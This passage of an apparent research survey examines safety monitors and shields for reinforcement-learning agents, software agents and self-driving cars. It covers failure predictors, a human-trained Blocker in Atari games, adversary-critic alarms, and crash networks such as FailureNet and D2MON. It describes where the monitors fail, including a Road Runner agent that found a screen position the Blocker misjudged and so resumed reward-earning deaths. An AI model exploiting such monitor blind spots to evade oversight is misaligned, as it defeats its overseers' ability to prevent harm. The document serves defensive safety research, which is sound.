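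Such estimates can also help a developer choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training and tried to pick the most reliable. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen by the end of the evaluation, so there was no way to choose between them. With the predictor's help, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

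### How good an alarm it would make

This predictor screens situations before a run and doesn't monitor the agent's actions, so its output stays the same if the car starts to drift towards a wall on an easy track. It could still serve as an alarm at the start of a run, for example by alerting a person to take over. Uesato and colleagues built it for testing and don't report a detection rate, but their search results allow a rough estimate.

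When the program picked the riskiest of 10,000 poses, the humanoid fell about once in 33 runs. A monitor that flagged the riskiest 1 pose in 10,000 would then detect about one fall every 330,000 runs. Falls happen about once in 110,000 runs, so the monitor would detect roughly a third of them. Uesato and colleagues also had the program choose among 1,000 poses, which took 173 runs per fall, and among 100,000, which took 11. By the same arithmetic, a monitor would detect about 64% of falls if it flagged 1 pose in 1,000, and about 10% if it flagged 1 in 100,000.

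These are good results for such a rare failure. But even the most cautious of these three monitors would miss about a third of the falls, and only one in 173 of its alarms would precede a fall.

### Do different agents fail in the same situations?

All of this assumes that the weaker agents' failures are related to the final agent's. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), Biagiola and Tonella tested the idea on three tasks: parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. They too trained a classifier on the starting situations that an agent had failed or passed during training. Their program takes one situation and repeatedly changes the details that most affect the predicted risk, whereas Uesato and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of many random situations. The program found 50% more failures of the finished agent than the earlier method,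 and the failures were on average 78% more diverse. So failures during training helped predict the finished agent's failures in these tasks too, but picking the top score from random situations had missed many kinds of failure.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reused attacks instead of recordings. Their adversary controls a pedestrian and is trained to get it hit by a simulated car that has a blind spot. They tested whether training an adversary against earlier cars helps it attack the next one. They expected old attacks to remain largely useful when a car improves, which they simulated by narrowing its blind spot from 30° to 6°. An old attack may not work at all if the next car is about as good but has its blind spot in a different direction. Continuing to train an old adversary often gave a worse final result than training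 a new one from scratch. They got better results from a network that learns when to rely on each old adversary and when to rely on a new one.

More recent driving research has tested whether failures carry over between drivers, though not from weak drivers to strong ones in particular. *Challenger* (2025) selected scenes in which one of four driving models crashed, and found that a substantial portion of them also made other models crash. The test was lenient, since a single crash in any sample of a scene was enough to count. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports that failures found against one fixed driver also transferred to different kinds of controllers. But *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes two drivers that had the same failure rate, 51.43%, and crashed in clearly different ways. A monitor that had learned to recognise one driver's crashes might miss the other's.

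Language models that write software provide the closest recent test of the factorisation. A standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, gives each task a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and sets

log(odds of failure) = difficulty − ability.

When failures are rare, the probability of failure is close to the odds, which are e^difficulty × e^−ability. This is a factor for the task times a factor for the agent, as in g(x)h(θ).

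In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined 3,492 attempts by seven language models to fix bugs in real software, of which 994 failed. They scored each bug by the share of 16 other models that had failed to fix it. This score predicted failure with an *AUROC* of 0.92, although it used no information from the attempt. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. In repeated attempts by two older models, 53% of the variation in outcomes came from the difficulty of the bug, 42% from differences between attempts by the same model, and 4.6% from a model being unusually good or bad at a particular bug.

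The factorisation leaves out roughly that 4.6%. It was concentrated in a few bugs, with the weaker model repeatedly beating the stronger one on only about 15 of 522. Such exceptions matter more for a safety monitor than their number suggests, because a weaker agent provides no examples of the failures that only the stronger agent has.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same pattern with two other models, each of which attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The correlation between the two models' success rates on each task was 0.863. Both papers support the idea that agents share a ranking of situations from easy to hard. But failing to fix a bug is harmless and common, happening in 28% of the attempts that Shi and Assunção examined. These results don't establish whether the ranking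 holds for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The humanoid experiment is still the best evidence here on that question.

### A person who blocks mistakes

Early failures do little harm in a simulator, but an agent that learns in the real world would have to cause real accidents. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents that never make a catastrophic mistake, even while learning. They chose one event in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. In each game, a correction at the last moment can prevent the catastrophe.

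For the first four and a half hours, a person checked the agent's proposed action at every frame of a slowed-down game. If the action was catastrophic, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. For the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed, the Blocker took over both detecting and blocking catastrophic actions. The researchers set its alarm threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid missing catastrophic actions.

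This worked completely in Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including a reckless policy that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That is encouraging, but the zone is just a strip of the screen, and a paddle about to enter it looks much the same whichever agent controls it.

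An agent that responds to correction stops making the mistakes that the monitor still needs to learn from. In Space Invaders, once the person had stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and no longer went near the other two. Collecting examples for those two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours of watching, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

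Road Runner was harder. Agents in this game can discover that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the Coyote killed it. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the Blocker misjudged it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

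The agent tried actions at random, without setting out to deceive the classifier, and reinforcement learning strengthened the ones that earned points, including deaths that the Blocker failed to stop. Theory predicts that optimisation will weaken a classifier in this way. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight.

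### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time this method takes:

time = time per label × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time. It took so little time because the agent was a beginner. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The beginner supplied catastrophes about 600 times as fast, which is the advantage that r measures in the factorisation.

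In harder games, a person would have to watch even a beginner agent for too long. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, which would take a person at least a year to watch. One remedy Saunders and colleagues suggest is to train an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would make it a reckless policy.

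Penalties alone could not replace the Blocker. When the researchers stopped blocking the agent but kept the large penalty for each catastrophe, the agent never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. When they stopped training and had the agent always choose its most likely action, attempted catastrophes fell to zero.

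### Crash Prediction Networks

A car's monitor can also learn from the crashes of a reinforcement-learning driver, with no person there to prevent them. *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network* (Nair, Shafaei and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a network on the situations such a driver meets, the actions it takes and whether it then crashes. On the road, the network would check each action of the car's actual driving software and switch to a fail-safe mode if it predicted a crash.

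*An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2021) tested the idea in the driving simulator CARLA. The training set held 18,000 examples, a third of them unsafe, with images from three cameras on the front of the car. The test used two simulated towns that were not in the training set. A network that received only the current images and the proposed action detected 57% of the unsafe cases. Doubling the training penalty for a missed crash raised this to 68%. A network that received the last ten frames, which show movement, detected 74%. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the paper's other figures, was about 5.5%.

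In simulated rain, which the training set did not include, the ten-frame network's detection rate fell to 45%. Assuming a third of the rainy images were unsafe, as in the main test, its false alarm rate barely changed, at about 6%. An operator who judged the monitor by its alarms would therefore have had little sign that it was missing more than half of the crashes. In a version of the single-frame network, the detection rate rose from 57% to 69% in rain, but the false alarm rate also rose, from about 8% to about 42%. This version also estimated its uncertainty by making many predictions with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and measuring how much they varied. The predictions varied more in rain, so an operator could have used the variation as a warning that conditions were unfamiliar, but the calculation took ten times as long.

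Nair and colleagues changed the towns and the weather but did not test the monitor on a more skilled driver. Their results show that the monitor can miss many crashes even without a switch to a more skilled driver, which is the change that most concerns a developer who trains on a stand-in.

### Rating the situation or watching the run

The three monitors used different evidence, so they missed different failures. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues built uses only the starting situation, so it misses failures that begin in situations it rates as safe. The Blocker uses the current frame and the proposed action, so it can react during a run, but it failed when the agent reached a part of the screen where its examples were little help. The ten-frame crash network also uses the recent movement of the car and its surroundings, but it still missed a quarter of crashes in clear weather.

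The 2026 results for software agents suggest that a monitor that watches the run does no better than one that rates only the situation. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the records of attempts in progress, and these reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.63, compared with 0.92 for the difficulty of the bug. Adding these predictors to the difficulty score and the identity of the model brought no measurable improvement.

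Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated the two kinds of evidence by comparing only failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model. This holds difficulty constant, so a predictor has to find signs of failure in the attempt itself. Across 17 models, failures were harder to predict when the model was more capable. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. Three models from one family showed a similar trend on a separate set of tasks, where AUROC after ten steps was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

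This is a correlation, and the models differ in more than capability. Signs of failure also became clearer later in a run, so a monitor that can wait may do better. Even so, a developer who trains a monitor on a weak agent's behaviour has reason to expect a lower detection rate on a strong one. The developer also has reason to expect the weak agent's failures to predict where the strong agent will fail better than they predict how it will behave before it fails.

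## Simulated agents: an alarm taken from a policy trained to break the rules

Weak agents fail by accident, so developers who collect their failures have little control over which ones they get. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained simulated agents to break safety rules on purpose. Their method, AdvEx-RL, closely resembles the scheme of the reckless driver and its monitor, but it uses the reckless policy's own critic as the monitor instead of training a classifier on recordings of that policy.

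### From adversary to alarm

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives two signals, a reward for progress on the task and a cost for breaking a safety rule. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, which trains one policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Many algorithms do this by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. They raise the weight when the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below it.

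Rahman and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict when one policy has to learn both, so they train separate policies. The task policy learns only from the reward, while the adversary learns only from the cost and so learns to break the rules as soon as it can. The adversary's critic, Q_adv(s, a), estimates the total future cost, with later costs counting for less, if the agent takes action a in situation s and the adversary chooses every action after that. After training the adversary, they train a third policy, the safety policy, to behave as differently from it as possible.

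At run time the task policy proposes an action, and a shield checks whether

$$Q_{adv}(s,a) > T.$$

If so, the safety policy chooses the action instead. It keeps control until the task policy proposes an action that scores below the threshold T. Rahman and colleagues set T separately for each environment by testing how sensitive the results are to it. The adversary, critic and safety policy don't depend on the task, so a developer can reuse them with any task policy in the same environment.

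### What the alarm measures

Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1 and ends the run, and each step of delay multiplies the penalty by 0.9, the *discount factor*. If the adversary can crash the car in k steps, the score is 0.9^k (ignoring a bonus for randomness, discussed below). That is 0.66 for a crash four steps away and 0.59 for one five away, so a threshold of 0.6 raises an alarm whenever a crash is possible within four steps.

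The score measures how soon a driver who is trying to crash could do so, so the alarm in effect puts a buffer zone around every obstacle. The proposed action makes only a small difference, because the critic scores it as if the adversary took over next. When the car is three steps from a wall, driving towards it scores 0.9³, or 0.73. Steering away uses one step and leaves the car four steps from the wall, so it scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and raises no alarm.

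No driver can crash sooner than the best possible adversary, so if the critic is exact and the simulator has no randomness, the alarm sounds in each of the last four steps before a crash, whoever is driving. But it also gives false alarms. A skilled driver in a narrow lane, with a barrier two steps away on each side, sets it off continually, even if that driver hits a barrier only once in a million trips.

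The alarm can also come too late. Suppose a car that cannot steer or brake is sliding on ice towards a cliff edge ten steps ahead. The crash is already certain, but the critic's score is only 0.35.

| Situation | Adversary's critic | Chance of a crash with the actual driver | Chance of a crash with the best possible driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled driver in a narrow lane, barrier two steps away | 0.81 | one in a million | 0 |
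| Car sliding on ice, cliff edge ten steps ahead | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm sounds for the safe car but does not sound for the doomed one until it is four steps from the edge. A discount factor closer to 1 gives an earlier warning on the ice but widens the buffer zone. With a factor of 0.99, the same threshold covers every crash within 50 steps. With no discount, every situation from which the adversary can eventually crash scores 1, so the score no longer distinguishes between them.

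The bonus for randomness makes the threshold harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues trained the adversary with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an algorithm that pays a policy extra for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. In the notation of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, the value of a situation is

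$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\right],$$

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a and α sets the size of the bonus. On an endless empty road, an adversary with three equally good actions collects α log 3 per step. With α at 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, those bonuses alone bring the critic's score to about 0.49, although no crash is possible. A developer therefore can't work out T from a desired warning distance and has to tune it by experiment.

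### Does differing from the adversary make a policy safe?

An alarm needs something to hand control to. Rahman and colleagues base their safety policy on a theorem: increasing a policy's divergence from the adversary reduces its probability of breaking a safety rule. They measure the difference by *KL divergence*, which for a single decision is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{adv})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{adv}(a)}.$$

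It is large when the policy often chooses actions that the adversary rarely chooses.

A policy can differ from the adversary and still fail in another way. Suppose an agent on a narrow ridge can go left, go right or stop, and both left and right lead over a cliff. The adversary has learned to go left 98% of the time, and it goes right or stops 1% of the time each. A policy that always stops and one that always goes right both have a divergence from the adversary of log 100, or about 4.6, but the second goes over the cliff every time. If the adversary always went left, both divergences would be infinite.

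The published proof doesn't exclude this case. One of its steps is an inequality that can be rearranged to show that a policy's expected cost is at most its divergence from the adversary plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. This upper bound rises as the divergence grows, so it can't show that a policy becomes safer by diverging further.

The bonus for randomness partly repairs the argument. Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022) explain in *SAAC* that this kind of training produces a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), so it spreads its choices over actions that are about equally good. On the ridge, an ideal adversary of this kind would go left or right with equal probability. If α is 0.05, a crash has a cost of 1 and stopping ends the run safely, it would stop only about once in a billion decisions. The divergence is now 0.69 for always going right and 20.7 for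 always stopping. Among policies that always choose the same action, the divergence therefore ranks the options in exactly the reverse order of the adversary's critic, as the theorem requires.

Real training gives only an approximation. The adversary may find the left-hand cliff early and rarely try the right-hand one. A network that has to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million will also make large errors.

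Rahman and colleagues also add the critic to the safety policy's objective, to steer it towards safer situations as well as away from the adversary. The added term estimates the cost if the safety policy chooses the current action and the next one, and the adversary drives from then on. For the adversary that goes left 98% of the time, this breaks the tie. If going right costs 1 and stopping costs nothing, going right scores 4.6 − 1 = 3.6 and stopping scores 4.6. But the term is only as large as the cost of a crash. If the adversary goes right just 0.1% of the time and still stops 1% of the time, going right scores 6.9 − 1 = 5.9, and the safety policy goes over the cliff after all. (The published formula gives the adversary's probability the opposite sign, which would reward imitating the adversary. The surrounding text describes the reverse, so this is probably a misprint.)

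### What the adversary must have explored

The argument also assumes that the adversary has explored the environment sufficiently and is optimal, meaning that no other policy could accumulate more cost. Otherwise, its critic tends to underestimate the danger. A failure that the adversary never learned to cause adds nothing to the score, so the alarm may not go off as the task policy approaches that failure.

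These two requirements conflict. Suppose every run starts five steps from a wall and 20 steps from a dangerous crossing. Crashing into the wall is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, to the adversary, and crashing at the crossing is worth 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Breaking a safety rule ends the run, so an optimal adversary drives into the wall and never reaches the crossing. The critic's score at the crossing then depends on what the adversary tried before it learned to prefer the wall, or on extrapolation. Varied starting positions and the bonus for randomness both help, and they may be enough in a small maze, but a road network has far more places that the adversary could miss.

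Rahman and colleagues train the safety policy starting from situations reached by the adversary, the task policy or random actions. This gives the safety policy more varied experience, but the score that triggers the alarm still comes from the adversary's training.

They also assume that every situation has at least one action that leads to safety. The car on the ice violates this assumption, as does any vehicle with enough momentum. This is one reason to be careful about generalizing from a slow agent in a maze.

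### How well it worked

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL on a maze and two navigation tasks, in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting walls, obstacles or boundaries. They also tested it on tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. They compared it with seven other methods, including plain SAC with no safety measures, and averaged each result over 100 test episodes.

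Without interference, the other methods had optimal safety scores, so AdvEx-RL had no room to improve on them. The researchers also tested the methods with some of the agent's actions replaced, either by random ones or by ones an attacker had chosen to do harm. Most of the other methods became much less safe as the replacements became more frequent, especially when the actions were harmful rather than random. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75%. It also outscored the other methods on a navigation task where the environment's physics, such as air resistance, varied ten times as much as in training, though the change lowered its own score too.

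The 75% averages the scores of individual episodes. An episode with no violation scores 100%, and any other episode scores the fraction of its maximum length that passed before the violation. The figure is therefore not a detection rate or the share of episodes without an accident. If episodes last up to 100 steps and every one ends in a crash at step 76, the score is 76%, the same as for a system that crashes at once in 24% of episodes and never in the rest. The figure also measures the alarm, the safety policy and the task policy working together, so a good safety policy could make up for an alarm that sounds too often.

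The results fit what the critic measures, which is how quickly a malicious driver could cause a crash. This is a good estimate of the real danger when an attacker chooses many of the actions. If the attacker controls each step with probability one half, it gets four steps in a row about 6% of the time. A competent driver who isn't under attack hardly ever makes four malicious moves in a row, so the same score greatly overstates the danger for that driver. The experiments show that an adversary's critic can be useful against hostile interference, but they give much less reason to expect it to detect a good driver's own mistakes.

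Handing control back and forth could also trap the agent in an endless loop, with the safety policy steering it away from an obstacle and the task policy steering it straight back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes, searching 20 steps ahead, and found none. They point out that a loop might be acceptable for an expensive robot that can wait for someone to fetch it.

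### Training the adversary and the agent together

Flet-Berliac and Basu use an adversary differently. Their algorithm, SAAC, trains an adversary alongside the agent to make the agent safer during training. They start from the standard problem of earning reward while keeping risk below a limit. Because risk is hard to estimate, they replace it with the value an adversary can achieve by trying to increase risk. The agent's resulting objective is the usual one plus a term that pushes its policy away from the adversary's, and SAAC adjusts the strength of that term automatically.

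In SAAC, only the agent acts in the environment. The adversary learns from the agent's stored experience which actions would have led to a broken rule. This avoids running a reckless policy in the environment, which matters if the agent is a physical robot. But failures become scarce again as the agent improves. In AdvEx-RL, the adversary itself acts in the environment, so it can produce as many crashes as the developer has time to simulate.

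On simulated control tasks, Flet-Berliac and Basu report that SAAC broke safety constraints less often than plain SAC and methods designed to avoid risk, and learned faster. The push away from the adversary has the same weakness on the ridge as AdvEx-RL's safety policy, but the task reward also guides SAAC's agent, which usually loses that reward if it goes over a cliff.

### Critics that learn without an adversary

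Rahman and colleagues took the idea of a threshold on a critic from two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, both among the seven they compared with their own. They say that SQRL trains its safety critic by exploring a separate practice environment, while Recovery RL trains one on demonstrations collected under human supervision. Recovery RL had the second-best safety under heavy interference, which they suggest may be because experts had given it examples of unsafe behaviour. If they are right, either an adversary or a person staging accidents could supply such examples.

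A safety critic can be cautious without being trained against an adversary. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to give a deliberately conservative estimate of safety, so that a partly trained agent can keep exploring while avoiding catastrophic situations. The conservatism allows for error in the estimate and doesn't assume that the agent is trying to fail.

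*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that two of AdvEx-RL's three authors also worked on, trains a critic to predict the risk if the task policy itself keeps choosing the actions. The critic needs no access to the policy's internal structure. In the narrow-lane example, an accurate critic of this kind would give the skilled driver a score close to zero. Shefin and colleagues use the critic to explain an agent's behaviour to people and to find the agent's weak points. They collect 500 episodes, pick out the situations with the highest predicted risk, and attack the agent there. At an attack rate of 50%, this cut the safety of an agent trained with plain SAC by about 72%. The researchers then repaired the agent by adding a shield and a safety policy.

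A critic trained to predict the actual driver's failures has few examples to learn from. If an agent fails in one episode in 10,000, a set of 500 episodes has about a 95% chance of containing no failures. The adversary's critic avoids this problem because it has the easier task of predicting failures by a policy trained to break the rules.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, deal with the shortage of failures by storing the ones that occur. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and a critic to predict whether it would stay upright for the next H steps. The critic's outcome labels come from what the robot did while it was learning. The critic gives more weight to failures that happen soon than to those near the end of the H steps, because a distant fall is less certain to be linked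 to the present situation.

Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training, so that the critic doesn't lose what it learned from earlier falls as the robot improves. The stored falls come from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, the same kind of source that Uesato and colleagues used. Ju and colleagues also train several critics from different random starting points and use the most pessimistic prediction. When the critics predict danger, the shield changes the proposed action only as much as it calculates is needed to keep the robot safe.

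The critics learned on flat ground, and the tests added rough terrain, random errors in the robot's actions and sudden shoves. Without a shield, the robot's success rate fell sharply even when errors in its actions were rare. With the shield, the rate stayed much higher, and it was higher than with a shield that looked only one step ahead. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. At 50 steps, the critic tended to become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, so the shield interfered more often, the robot earned less reward, and in some tests it succeeded less often.

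An adversary's critic can look equally far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.6, it would sound the alarm for any crash possible within 25 steps. This would probably be useless for a walking robot, because an adversary can make the robot fall from almost any position within half a second. The critic that Ju and colleagues trained has to distinguish between positions where the robot usually recovers under its own policy and positions where it usually falls. They didn't compare the two kinds of critic, and no experiment described here does so on the same task.

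### Shields computed from a model

If the developer can write down how the environment behaves, a program can calculate the danger and nothing has to crash, even in simulation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that does this for small grid worlds and other environments that a user can describe in a formal language. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

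$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\times(\text{lowest achievable probability of failure from } s').$$

This assumption is the opposite of the one in AdvEx-RL, where the worst possible driver takes over after the action. It correctly gives the car in the narrow lane a risk of 0 and the car on the ice a risk of 1. In one example, the user forbids any action with more than a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The shield can remove such actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, or replace them afterwards.

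Assuming the safest possible behaviour makes sense only if the shield stays on to stop the next bad action too. With this assumption, an alarm that only notified someone would come very late, because it wouldn't sound while a perfect driver could still escape. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes 20 independent 5% risks has a 64% chance of failing at least once.

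For worst-case guarantees, Pranger and Könighofer let an opponent control the parts of the environment that would otherwise behave randomly, such as the movements of other agents. The danger comes from the environment rather than from a reckless policy, and the shield protects the agent against anything the opponent can do. This guarantee holds only for the model of the environment, which takes expertise and a lot of work to write. They name this as the main remaining obstacle, and their tool automates it only for their own grid worlds.

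*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) combines a model with a learned adversary, for robots whose movements are too complicated to analyse exhaustively. The adversary controls only a disturbance of limited strength, which represents wind, uneven ground or errors in the simulator, while a second policy learns to keep the robot safe despite it. The paper calls a situation safe if one control policy can avoid failure forever against every disturbance within the limit. The score for a run is its smallest safety margin, for example the closest the car comes to a wall. A skilled driver in a narrow lane scores well as long as steering can overcome the disturbance, while a car that is certain to go over an edge scores badly however far away the edge is.

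ISAACS trains the two sides in alternation, so training can cycle instead of converging, as in the game between speeding and drifting. To counter this, Hsu and colleagues play policies against one another and rank them on a leaderboard. A successor, *MAGICS* (2024), lets one side learn faster than the other and proves that training then converges to a minimax solution if it starts close enough to one. In the same line of work, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to construct barrier functions, which score the safety of a situation and limit how fast that score may fall.

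Hsu and colleagues add a safety check rather than rely on the learned policies alone. Before the car takes an action, their filter simulates that action followed by the learned safety policy, and works out every position the car could reach under any permitted disturbance. If none of those positions involves a collision, the car takes the action. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed the check.

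They tested this on a simulated racing car simple enough that they could compute the true worst disturbance numerically and attack the car with it, as well as with the learned adversary. With the filter, the car never broke a safety rule, though it drove somewhat more cautiously than the exact solution required. When they used the learned model directly, as AdvEx-RL uses its critic, it mostly performed well, but the car sometimes broke a safety rule.

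## Vehicles and robots: monitors trained on staged failures and monitors trained without them

Deliberately crashing full-size cars is dangerous and expensive, so most staged failures take place in simulation. Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023), in *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, instead used real cars at one-tenth scale. The cars drive around a miniature city with intersections, roundabouts and working traffic lights. Each carries a laser scanner and a camera and runs a complete driving system, from route planning to steering. The monitor, FailureNet, is part of the intersection rather than any one car. It receives an approaching car's position and heading twice a second and warns other self-driving cars nearby if it detects a likely fault.

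### Reckless drivers in a miniature city

FailureNet is a *recurrent* neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. Its output therefore depends on how a car has been moving as well as on where it is. Buckman and colleagues tested it on four kinds of reckless driving:

- **Control noise.** A program adds a regular wave to the steering commands, so that the car weaves, and adds random amounts to the speed commands.
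- **Lane shift.** The lane detector reports the outer lane line in the wrong place, and the car follows a path displaced by about half the error.
- **Speeding.** The car aims for 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.3.
- **Manual driving.** A person drives the car recklessly by remote control.

To collect training data, the researchers let one car at a time drive around the city, with a person ready to take over after a collision. This produced more than three hours of driving, which they cut into overlapping sequences to get more examples.

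The researchers also deleted the recordings from immediately before and after each intersection. They had switched off collision avoidance and obedience to traffic lights in the faulty cars so that the faults would have consequences, and a network could have learned to label any car that ran a red light as reckless while ignoring the weaving. The missing collision avoidance gave no such clue because there was only one car on the road. When they later tested the network, they excluded its output around each collision so that recognising the moment when a person took over would not improve its score.

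FailureNet's labels record whether a fault was active, not whether a crash followed, so they are source labels. This matters less for a monitor watching an intersection than for one inside a car. Any car approaching the intersection may have a fault, and the monitor has to pick out the ones that do. A monitor for a single competent driver has to find the occasional mistakes of a system with no planted fault, and FailureNet's training set has no examples of those.

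### From recordings to hardware

The network performed much better on recordings than with cars on the road. The table compares its best version on the recordings with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a car goes too fast. The first four rows are detection rates.

| | FailureNet, recordings | FailureNet, hardware | Speed rule, recordings | Speed rule, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control noise | 97% | 79% | 84% | 100% |
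| Lane shift | 98% | 90% | 7% | 8% |
| Manual driving | 96% | 95% | 0.3% | 98% |
| Speeding | 99% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 0.9% | 16% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 84% | 71% | 73% |

The overall figures are not plain averages of the rows. Another version of FailureNet also reached 84% on hardware, and a third reached 79%. A network without recurrence fell from 97% on recordings to 74% on hardware. A Kalman filter, which predicts a car's next position and flags large deviations, reached 71% and raised false alarms on 79% of normal driving.

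The hardware test lasted only three minutes for each method and type of driving, with one prediction per second, so a false alarm rate of 16% means a false warning about a normal car every six seconds on average. The speed rule beat the network in every hardware test except lane shift. Averaged equally over the four faults, the rule detected 77% of the reckless driving with no false alarms, while the network detected 83% but raised many false alarms. The network's advantage was that it could detect a car driving in the wrong part of the lane at a normal speed.

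The speed rule did so well partly because engineers had scripted the speeding. All the speeding cars aimed for one speed and all the normal cars for another, so a threshold between the two separated them perfectly. If the researchers had instead rewarded a reckless policy for crashing without setting off the speed alarm, training would have favored speeds just below the threshold.

Scripting also lets the engineers choose how severe each fault is, and the faulty cars can keep driving around the city for long periods. But scripted faults don't change in response to what the monitor misses.

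The manual driving comes closest to a test on unfamiliar recklessness, but Buckman and colleagues don't say whether the training set included any manual driving. The person seems to have driven differently in the two tests, because the speed rule flagged almost none of the manual driving in the recordings and almost all of it on hardware. The network's detection rate barely changed. This is encouraging, although a network trained on speeding cars should easily detect a fast driver. The researchers describe their approach as general to various types of failure. A direct test of that claim would be to leave one fault out of training and check whether the network still detects it.

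### Multiplying nine crashes

In *D2MON*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They left Apollo unchanged and varied the traffic around it using *fuzzing*, which tests software with many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. An existing tool, AV-FUZZER, started with random speeds and lane changes for the other vehicles, then repeatedly altered them to bring Apollo closer to a crash. Apollo drove its own car throughout, so the mistakes were its own. The researchers counted only crashes in which the front of Apollo's car hit the back of another vehicle.

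Ten hours of fuzzing produced nine crashes. To get more, the researchers sorted the nine into two groups of similar crashes and varied the other vehicles' speeds by 10%. More than 70% of the variations also ended in a crash, giving about 500 crashes per group. They trained a separate network for each group on 400 crashes, 200 near misses and 200 random drives. The near misses are useful because a network that treats every close approach as a crash is penalised for it during training.

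Like the Crash Prediction Network, D2MON learned from outcome labels. Each of its two networks receives 1.25 seconds of driving and predicts whether the next two seconds will be dangerous. If either predicts danger, the car brakes as hard as it can. In 500 test drives, the car crashed three times with the monitor and either 313 or 303 times without it, since the paper gives both figures. On either count, the monitor prevented about 99% of the crashes.

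That figure comes from the easiest kind of test, because the 500 drives were all variations on one new fuzzed scenario for each group, made by the same 10% changes in speed. The result shows that, on a two-lane road, the monitor can recognise crashes very similar to the ones it learned from, but not how it would handle a kind of crash that AV-FUZZER had not found.

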